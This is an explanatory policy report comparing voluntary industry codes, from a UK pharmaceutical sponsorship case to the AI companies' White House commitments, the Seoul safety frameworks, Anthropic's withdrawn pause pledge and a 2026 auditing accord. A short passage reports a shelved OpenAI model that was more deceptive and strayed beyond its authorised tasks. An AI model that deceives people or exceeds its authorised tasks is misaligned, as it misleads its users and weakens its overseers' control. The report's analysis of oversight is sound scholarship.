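Novo Nordisk also paid for a "patient group direction" for anyone who completed the course and wanted one. This document lets pharmacists and other health professionals supply a medicine to suitable patients without an individual prescription. The one on offer normally cost £79 and covered only Saxenda, Novo Nordisk's weight-loss drug. By July 2021, 4,399 people had completed the course and 599 had activated the document.

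PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3525/6/21* (2025) describes the course material. The webinar covered Saxenda in detail and mentioned other drugs on only two slides. The notes to a slide comparing three drugs gave side effects for the other two but not for Saxenda, though later notes mentioned Saxenda's side effects. Another slide was titled "Pricing and Potential Profit". Novo Nordisk staff attended the sessions and followed up with participants who had agreed to be contacted.

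In June 2021 someone claiming to be a concerned health professional sent the PMCPA a screenshot of a LinkedIn post in which the training company advertised a free webinar. The post didn't mention Novo Nordisk, but the web page it linked to named the company as the sponsor. Novo Nordisk denied every breach and called the complaint "grossly defamatory". It suspected that the complaint had arisen from two employment disputes and that a rival company's employee might be involved. The panel still found a breach of every clause at issue. The post was public, so a PMCPA employee looking for such material could have found it without a complaint.

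Novo Nordisk argued that it had supported the training at arm's length and had only checked the facts about its own drug. It appealed against most of the rulings and lost in September 2022. At the hearing it admitted that the webinar would have failed its approval process if the company had made the material. The appeal board called the courses a large, disguised promotional campaign, publicly reprimanded the company and reported it to the ABPI's board.

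Most of the ABPI's board members wanted to suspend Novo Nordisk immediately, but suspension needed a 75% majority, so they ordered an audit instead. The audit suggested that the company was only then beginning to put proper compliance systems in place. In March 2023 the board voted unanimously to suspend it for two years. *Novo Nordisk apologises for undisclosed sponsorship of weight management training* reports that Pinder Sahota, who had previously run the company's British business, stood aside as ABPI president while the board considered the case.

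The suspension excluded Novo Nordisk from the ABPI's board, working groups and policy briefings. Policy & Medicine's *Novo Nordisk Suspended as ABPI Member for Serious Breaches* describes it as only the eighth sanction of this severity in 40 years. The company remained subject to the code and could still sell all its medicines in Britain. The Royal College of Physicians and the Royal College of General Practitioners also ended their partnerships with the company and returned outstanding grants, according to the University of Bath.

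The conditions may have mattered more than the loss of membership. Novo Nordisk had to accept two more audits, report regularly on its progress and submit its material for pre-vetting. These conditions put the company's internal systems under outside scrutiny, which a fine or a withdrawn advertisement would not have done. In April 2024 the ABPI's board still doubted that the company's global leadership had taken the case seriously enough. By March 2025 the board was satisfied, and it voted unanimously to readmit the company without further conditions.

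They came too late to help anyone the courses had misled. Novo Nordisk first promised to stop in June 2022, exactly a year after the complaint and about six months after its sponsorship agreement was due to end. PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3711/11/22* describes a further complaint, which alleged that similar training had remained active after the first ruling. Between 2019 and 2023, the PMCPA ruled against the company ten times over its marketing of the same drug, Saxenda.

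### What a large number of complaints shows

When Zetterqvist and colleagues published their results in 2015, the ABPI called them "simply proof" that the system worked, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. The European industry federation also thought the violations showed how well self-regulation identified misconduct. It pointed out that the study gave no figure for the promotional material that followed the code. The researchers replied that undetected breaches would make their count too low.

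The ABPI and its critics still disagree about whether the code works. *Self-regulation of UK's pharmaceutical industry* (Ozieranski, Mulinari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the PMCPA received 149 complaints in 2023, compared with 103 for its counterpart in Switzerland, 59 in Sweden and 22 in Germany. The ABPI treats the high British number as evidence of effective regulation. Its critics cite more than a thousand breaches, many by the same companies, as evidence that the code isn't a deterrent.

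The count alone can't settle this, because it depends on three quantities:

recorded breaches = items of promotion × share that break the code × share of breaches detected

Two invented countries could record the same number for opposite reasons:

| | Items of promotion | Share in breach | Share detected | Recorded breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10,000 | 2% | 50% | 100 |
| Country B | 10,000 | 10% | 10% | 100 |

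Country A has a much better system, even though its official statistics look identical to Country B's. If B doubled its detection rate and nothing else changed, its recorded breaches would double, and a critic might wrongly conclude that its companies were behaving worse.

The ABPI is probably right that Britain detects more breaches than most countries. Mulinari and colleagues reached the same conclusion after comparing recent data from 30 European self-regulatory bodies, and they suspect that many breaches elsewhere go undetected or unreported. But a code also needs to deter breaches, and if the penalties did so, fewer companies should break the code again after a ruling. The many repeat offenders are therefore evidence against the ABPI's broader claim that the system works, although this evidence is weaker because researchers can't adjust for how much each company promotes.

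Independent reviewers could settle much of the dispute by judging a random sample of promotional material every year, without knowing which items the PMCPA had ruled on. The share in breach would show how well companies follow the code, and comparing the reviewers' list with the PMCPA's would show how many breaches the system misses. The sample would have to include sales visits as well as advertisements, perhaps through questionnaires like those in Vancouver and Montreal. Doing this before and after an increase in charges would help show whether larger penalties deter companies.

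Sweden already has some of the necessary data because companies send copies of their material to the examiner. Between 2004 and 2012 the number of copies fell by 41%, but rulings against companies fell by only 23%. Rulings per copy therefore rose by about 30%, even though the fall in total rulings made the industry look better behaved. Journal advertisements accounted for most of the drop in copies, so the higher rate may partly reflect a change in the kinds of promotion companies used. Even this rough calculation isn't possible for Britain, where companies don't have to submit their material.

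## The 2023 White House commitments on AI

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the White House eight voluntary commitments, the first major ones that AI companies had made to a government. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Unlike Britain's medicines code, the commitments came with no body to rule on complaints, no published case reports and no regulator to fall back on. Researchers later scored all 16 companies on how well they had kept their commitments, and the average score was 53%.

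### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments. In brief, the companies would:

1. Red-team their models, which means having people inside and outside the company attack a model to find dangerous behaviour.
2. Share information about risks with each other and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.
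4. Encourage outsiders to find and report faults, for example by paying rewards.
5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, through watermarks or records of origin.
6. Publish reports on each major new model's abilities, limits and safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

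The eighth commitment overlaps with products the companies already hoped to sell. More seriously, none of the eight commitments requires a company to hold back a model that does badly in its tests. A company could discover that its model helps people make biological weapons, report this and release the model without clearly breaking any commitment. Companies first jointly promised to set limits on such releases at Seoul in 2024.

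A scope clause narrowed the promises further. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. Every model on the market in July 2023 was therefore exempt from these commitments. It is unclear whether "current" meant the day of signing or the day of each later release. If it meant the day of signing, the commitments cover most of the important models released since then, but if it meant the day of each release, they don't cover a new model that is only the second best in the world.

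The companies that joined in September signed a different version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). It covered models more powerful than the best one the signing company had produced. This suited companies behind the frontier better, since they might never have released a model that the July clause covered. But the new version also softened some promises, and companies now promised to give significant attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". In both versions the red-teaming promise covers "major public releases", so it does not cover models that a company uses only internally.

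### How a promise becomes a score

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the text. They looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company got a point for each indicator that these documents showed it had met.

The third commitment, on model weights, became three indicators:

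| Phrase in the commitment | What a company had to show |
|---|---|
| "storing and working with the weights in an appropriately secure environment" | Security controls that specifically protect model weights. General cloud security did not count. |
| "a robust insider threat detection program" | A programme that covers its models or AI services |
| "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" | Restrictions on access to the weights themselves. Restrictions on data or code did not count. |

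Only five companies earned points for published evidence:

| Company | Secure environment | Insider threats | Limited access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |

The other 11 scored zero, so the average was 17%. Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it was doing so. Inflection restricted access to its data and code but did not mention weights. Anthropic missed its third point because its policy described tools for managing access without stating that they restricted access to weights. Anthropic might have earned the point by wording the policy more clearly, without changing its security.

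The study scores Palantir inconsistently. The 17% average counts the company as zero, but the detailed tables give it full marks by default because it does not build frontier models. Using the full marks would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero.

### The results

OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The averages for the eight commitments also varied widely:

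| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and records of origin | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reports of faults by outsiders | 34% |
| Model weight security | 17% |

The top figure is misleading because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking. Inflection got four of its 11 points this way. Without those four indicators, its score would fall from 37% to 27%. The eight companies that made such models still averaged 84%, so watermarking was a strength for most of them.

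Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 76%. Scoring at random would have produced agreement on about half, so the criteria left much to judgement. The whole team settled the disagreements by discussion. The researchers blame much of the difficulty on the wording of the commitments, and a promise of "protecting children" does seem hard to score consistently. Meta got that point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

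Earlier reviews reached similar conclusions with less detail. One year after the commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence "patchy". Wang and colleagues also cite an MIT Technology Review article for which six of the first seven signatories described what they had done. The article found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on information sharing and reports by outsiders.

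### What the scores cannot show

A company that kept a promise without publishing evidence scored the same as one that broke it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that companies promised to publish information only under the sixth commitment. That is slightly too generous, because the first commitment also says they will publicly disclose their red-teaming procedures. A company that reveals nothing about how it red-teams a model within the scope clause has therefore arguably broken its word. Companies did not promise to disclose how they guard their weights, and they may have a good reason not to, since the details could help a thief. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably say more without much danger.

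Companies also scored points for things they would have done anyway. Meta earned two points under the eighth commitment for a climate partnership and a course on deep learning, both of which it had publicised in 2022, the year before it signed. All 16 companies got the point for describing what their models can do, which they would surely have done to attract customers.

Nobody has compared signatories of the White House commitments with other companies, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care. A proper test would require scoring the signatories' practices just before they signed, as well as those of AI developers that never signed. The 53% figure is an estimate of how much of the promised conduct companies have documented. Until someone runs such a test, the effect of the promises could be anywhere from nothing to substantial.

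The total also weights every indicator equally, so a free course on AI skills earns as much as a programme to stop employees from stealing a frontier model. The researchers scored each company's flagship model whether or not the scope clause covered it. For Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a deliberately small model, and withheld a point because its report had no test results on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Microsoft could reasonably reply that the clause didn't cover Phi-4, because it was never more powerful than the industry frontier.

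### Why early signatories scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The gap was wider between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and the other companies. The six members had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

These two comparisons are nearly the same, because the first seven signatories were the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the average for the companies that signed in September, so signing early does not seem to have helped by itself. Extra time is also a weak explanation, since the September signatories had more than 15 months to publish evidence.

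Forum members scored higher partly because membership itself earned them two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. Leaving out both indicators narrows the gap only from about 34 percentage points to 30. The Forum's technical reports, which are partly meant to help companies keep voluntary commitments, may also have helped a little.

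The most likely explanation is that the list suited these companies from the start. The president and vice-president met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Those four companies founded the Forum in July and later got the four highest scores. They build frontier models and already published a lot about them, whereas Palantir and Salesforce mostly sell software to other organisations. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments.

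### No monitor, no judge and no penalty

The first of the six questions to ask of a voluntary code is who wrote it. Government officials drew up these commitments in consultation with technology executives, according to *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, which adds that the companies may already have been following most of them. The government's involvement did not make the rules demanding. It is at least as important that the commitments do not cover models already on the market or models that companies use only internally, and that they impose no duty to stop a release.

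Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept their commitments. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that some commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Even under the infant formula code, which is weak on enforcement, governments are supposed to monitor companies and campaigners are supposed to report violations. The White House commitments left monitoring to any researcher or journalist who chose to do it, and the first comprehensive study appeared two years after the first companies signed.

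There was also no panel to rule on disputed breaches, so each company's own interpretation stands. Meta says it met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues disagree because they think the commitment requires companies to share more than they tell the public. Salesforce counts a reward programme for reporting security faults towards its commitments, although it does not specify that the programme covers its AI systems.

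Companies faced no fine or suspension for breaking the commitments, so F in the deterrence condition was zero. They risked only their reputations, which they were unlikely to lose over conduct that outsiders could not see, such as how they secured model weights.

No law backed the commitments in 2023, but the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". That October, President Biden issued an executive order that built on them and imposed some mandatory requirements. By contrast, the 1964 cigarette code helped the industry delay a rule. The AI companies may still have hoped to pre-empt stricter rules by signing, but the commitments did not prevent the order.

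Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments. Each promise should specify its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. Promises should also fit the companies that make them. For example, a company that trains no models should not promise to guard model weights. The White House's 2024 commitments on sexual images made without consent partly did this by giving Meta and Microsoft different duties. Finally, companies should publish evidence that outsiders can check, for example in a report six months after signing.

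The third recommendation would probably help most. If companies had promised such a report, anyone could see the breach if they failed to publish one. But companies would still write the reports themselves, and the health codes give little reason to trust a company's account of its own compliance, so someone else would have to check the reports against what the companies did.

### After the change of administration

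President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but the commitments did not depend on the order, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid them. The companies had said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The text remains online in an archive of the Biden White House's website.

In March 2025 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, reported that Anthropic had deleted the commitments from its website. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Later that year, Wang and colleagues cited Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments as a good example for other companies because it matched each promise with what the company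 had done. In the July 2026 version of that page, Anthropic links its work on risk assessment, cybersecurity and public reporting to other commitments, including those from Seoul and a G7 code.

It is now uncertain which of the 2023 commitments are still in force. Anthropic has published a separate framework to comply with California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and other regulations. A company could argue that such laws cover some of the same issues and have ended part of its promise. It could equally argue that the commitments were meant to last until federal rules arrived. Nobody was given the authority to settle the question, and the administration that negotiated the commitments has left office.

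## Company safety frameworks and Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

The White House commitments left companies free to release a model however badly it did in its tests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further, each promising to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below that level. Anthropic had made a similar pledge in 2023. It withdrew the pledge in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one company could make the world less safe if its competitors carried on.

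### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents. The companies repeated the White House promises in shortened form and added new ones:

- They would assess severe risks before deploying a frontier model and, "as appropriate", before and during its training.
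- They would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and check whether their models had crossed them.
- If they could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it at all.
- They would publish a safety framework explaining all this before the next summit, in France.
- They would explain how outsiders take part in checking their compliance, "if at all".

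Each company sets its own thresholds. It should seek input from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, but nobody has to approve the thresholds or decide whether a model has crossed one. A company could therefore keep its promise by setting a threshold so high or vague that no model would ever clearly reach it. Companies may also change their approach later if they publish their reasons.

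### Who published a framework

The deadline fell on 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had also signed days earlier (MLex, 2025). The Midas Project (2025), an AI watchdog, graded the 16 original signatories, giving Anthropic the best grade, a B-, and six companies an F. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the tracker showed that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

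By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework:

| Signed | Published a framework | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| February 2025 | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The Midas Project's six F grades probably went to the six companies in the top right of the table. xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and issued its final version that August. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published anything, but neither had five companies from elsewhere.

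The promise still seems to have had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit or around the same time, but companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The promise's deadline that February is a likely reason, though it cannot be the only one, because the European Union and California were also preparing laws that refer to such frameworks.

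### Why the frameworks scored poorly

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what the 12 published frameworks committed their companies to do. The researchers drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. Within each group, criteria the researchers thought more important counted for more.

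A framework scored between 0% and 100% on each criterion. A bare mention earned 10%, a partial answer 25% and a moderately detailed one 50%. A company that wrote "we may" scored lower than one that wrote "we will". Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in the four groups, and its average of 34% was the highest overall score. OpenAI followed with 33%, then G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

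Some of the lowest scores were on matters central to the Seoul promise:

| What a framework should contain | Scores |
|---|---|
| A clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short | Four companies got 50%, the other eight 25% or less |
| A definition of how much risk is acceptable | All below 25% |
| A process for finding unfamiliar kinds of risk | None above 10% |
| Measures against losing control of a model | Median 6% |
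| An executive in charge of risk | Median 0%, though Anthropic got 75% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All 0% |

Most companies described their thresholds in phrases such as "meaningful uplift", meaning real help to someone building a weapon, without saying how much help counts. xAI was more precise about misuse, specifying harm of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But no company stated what probability of such a disaster it would accept. A vague threshold makes a breach almost impossible to prove, so p, the chance of detection in the deterrence condition, is close to zero even if outsiders can see all the test results.

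The low scores are only partly due to the benchmark being deliberately demanding and the other industries having had decades to develop their practices. A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall is in governance, where companies could borrow ordinary practices such as internal audit from banks.

SaferAI carried out the study and had helped G42 write its framework, which may help explain why G42 came third. The scores also measure promises rather than conduct, so a company that ignored a long document would outscore one with good private safeguards and a short document. AI Lab Watch, a project that looks at a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead.

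Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their frameworks. xAI's draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and the final framework in August omitted those thresholds. The draft was not binding, but the sequence suggests that a threshold does little to restrain a company that can delete it. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and replaced the names of its oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". The study found no clear justification for these changes, although the Seoul text calls for companies to give their reasons publicly.

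### Anthropic's pledge from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to adopt stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as a promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

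Anthropic adjusted the policy several times before withdrawing this pledge. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had broken some of its own rules during the first year. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six. Disclosing the lapses was more than most companies have done, but Anthropic identified them, assessed them and relaxed the rule on test timing without an outside judge.

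In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for its next level of safeguards before building models that needed the current one. That May it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which mainly protect against people with modest resources making chemical or biological weapons. The same month, it narrowed the security part of the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It explained that the danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's restrictions, which theft by a few employees would hardly affect.

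By early 2026 models were close to some of the higher thresholds. On 10 February Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. On 24 February it issued version 3.0 of its safety framework without the pledge to pause.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

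In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed three problems. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

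Anthropic's central argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

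A pause removes the risk from the company's own next model but may increase the risk from other companies' models. Anthropic's argument works only if the increase is larger than the reduction. That could be true if a reckless rival is a few weeks behind and would gain customers, staff and influence from the pause. It is probably false if the nearest rival is far behind or equally careful, or if a pause would persuade governments and other companies to act. The argument is also open to abuse, because every developer can believe that it is more responsible than the others, and if they all reason this way, none of them will pause.

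### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company intends to pursue the industry recommendations but will not promise to follow them if other companies do not.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
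| If safeguards are not ready | Do not train or deploy the model | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for future models | Required levels, largely undefined at the top | Public goals that Anthropic can revise |
| If a rival lacks safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own requirements | Anthropic must explain how the comparison affected its decision |
| Outside checks | Roughly annual review of whether it followed its procedures | The same, plus review of risk reports in some cases |

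Anthropic lists the goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and grades its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it completed one goal in October 2026, nearly three months early. It had promised to find ways past its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. The goal was specific and dated, and Anthropic published the result. But Anthropic could have revised the goal if the work had gone badly, although it says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it misses them.

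Every three to six months, the company also publishes a risk report on how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the danger. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models as well as public ones. It lists as a limitation that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes. It includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so no substitute for an outside reviewer.

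Anthropic must seek an external review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, demands one. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, the trust must approve them, and they can publish anything except confidential information. Nestlé's audit commission had no such separation from the company's public relations. But Anthropic's reviewers can only criticise a decision, not stop it.

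A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if using AI to do AI research has dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. If progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI tools, then tools that keep it at its usual speed have doubled the rate. The July text does not count this as acceleration, because overall progress has not sped up. Anthropic has a reasonable argument that steady progress is less alarming than a runaway increase, but it is also setting a threshold that constrains its own conduct.

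The same definition governs the remaining promises to delay:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has a highly capable model, or will soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will do at least as well, and delay until it can.

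Neither of Anthropic's promises applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. In that situation, which is the one that worries people most, Anthropic has said only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

### A broken promise or an honest correction

Critics can point out that the pledge lasted only while it was easy to keep. Anthropic met the ASL-3 requirements at what it called reasonable cost, then removed the duty to pause before the more demanding levels applied. People who had joined, funded or trusted the company because of the pledge had no say in the change. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul promise not to develop a model with intolerable risks only 21 months earlier, and that promise contained no exception based on what competitors did. The cigarette companies similarly dismantled their code's enforcement once they no longer wanted it.

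Anthropic's defenders can reply that it did not lower its existing safeguards, since version 3.4 still requires it to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. It has also published its reasons at length, as the Seoul text requires. The old pledge also had an exception, because version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow in practice. But it warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on the company's own account.

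Anthropic's pledge is better described as withdrawn than broken, because Anthropic is not known to have crossed a threshold and then refused to pause. The distinction matters less to anyone who was relying on the pledge, because a promise to stop is valuable mainly when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic removed the promise for most of those cases. Stelling and colleagues gave version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework 34%, the highest score in their study, but that version is no longer in effect.

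The new policy may produce more useful information than the old one did, but how much this helps depends on whether anyone outside the company can act on a worrying report. In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to go public, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

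### Competitor clauses in other frameworks

Anthropic is not the only company whose safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Stelling and colleagues found related provisions at three others:

| Company | Provision |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may judge whether its safeguards are adequate by comparison with competitors' practices |
| Google DeepMind | It may justify deployment by how little risk its model adds to that from competitors' models |
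| Meta | Its threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |

Google DeepMind added its provision in version 3.0 of its framework. As worded, Meta's threshold might not apply to a Meta model if another company independently builds one that could help someone carry out the same attack, because neither model would uniquely enable it.

These clauses have a sensible purpose, because once a dangerous capability is freely available, a company that withholds it gives up sales and may protect nobody. The Frontier Model Forum argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

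Each company's standard becomes part of the others' baseline. Suppose company A releases a model with weak safeguards. Company B relaxes its own because the added risk is small, and company C then does the same, citing both. When A plans its next model, it can truthfully say that weak safeguards are normal in the industry. Each step adds only a little risk, but the total can be large.

The company that wants to relax its safeguards usually also decides whether a rival's model is dangerous enough to justify it. Under Anthropic's current policy, if a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The report must also set out what the company knows about its rivals and what it has done to encourage regulation. A chief executive can therefore no longer make the argument alone, although the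 board and the trust are both part of Anthropic's own governance.

### Two companies that held back

Companies have sometimes shown restraint when no outsider could force them to. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

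Withholding the model cost OpenAI the sales it would have made, and perhaps some of the money it had spent on training. The gap was short, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back, since customers do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Outsiders could see that the model had not come out, but they had to take the company's word for the test results and for how much those results influenced the decision.

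On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

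These steps are evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.0, because Anthropic paused nine months after giving up most of its duty to do so. They probably reduced its revenue and its lead somewhat, while prospective shareholders were watching. It is hard to estimate how much Anthropic lost from the training delay, because smaller-scale research continued and the company could use its computers for other work. The safety benefit may also be small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

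Amodei used the same essay to propose binding legislation for all frontier developers. The cigarette companies announced their code to avoid a binding rule, so the motive here looks different. However, a law that slowed every developer would also let Anthropic slow down without falling behind its competitors.

Customers can check that Anthropic has not released a new model to the public, but not whether it has started training one. Some employees would know, and the companies that supply its computing power might, but Anthropic could start early without the public finding out.

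## The September 2026 White House accord

An outside auditor with access to Anthropic's computers could check whether the company had really postponed its training run. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic and five other companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House, promising to hire external auditors. These auditors use access the company grants to check its conduct against stated rules. The accord provides for far more checking than the 2023 commitments did, but each company hires its own auditor and faces no penalty for failing an audit.

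### What the companies signed

Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here means AI. On the same day, Trump signed a separate order making "super intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

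The accord is two pages long, and signatures fill one of them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and they should stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
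2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

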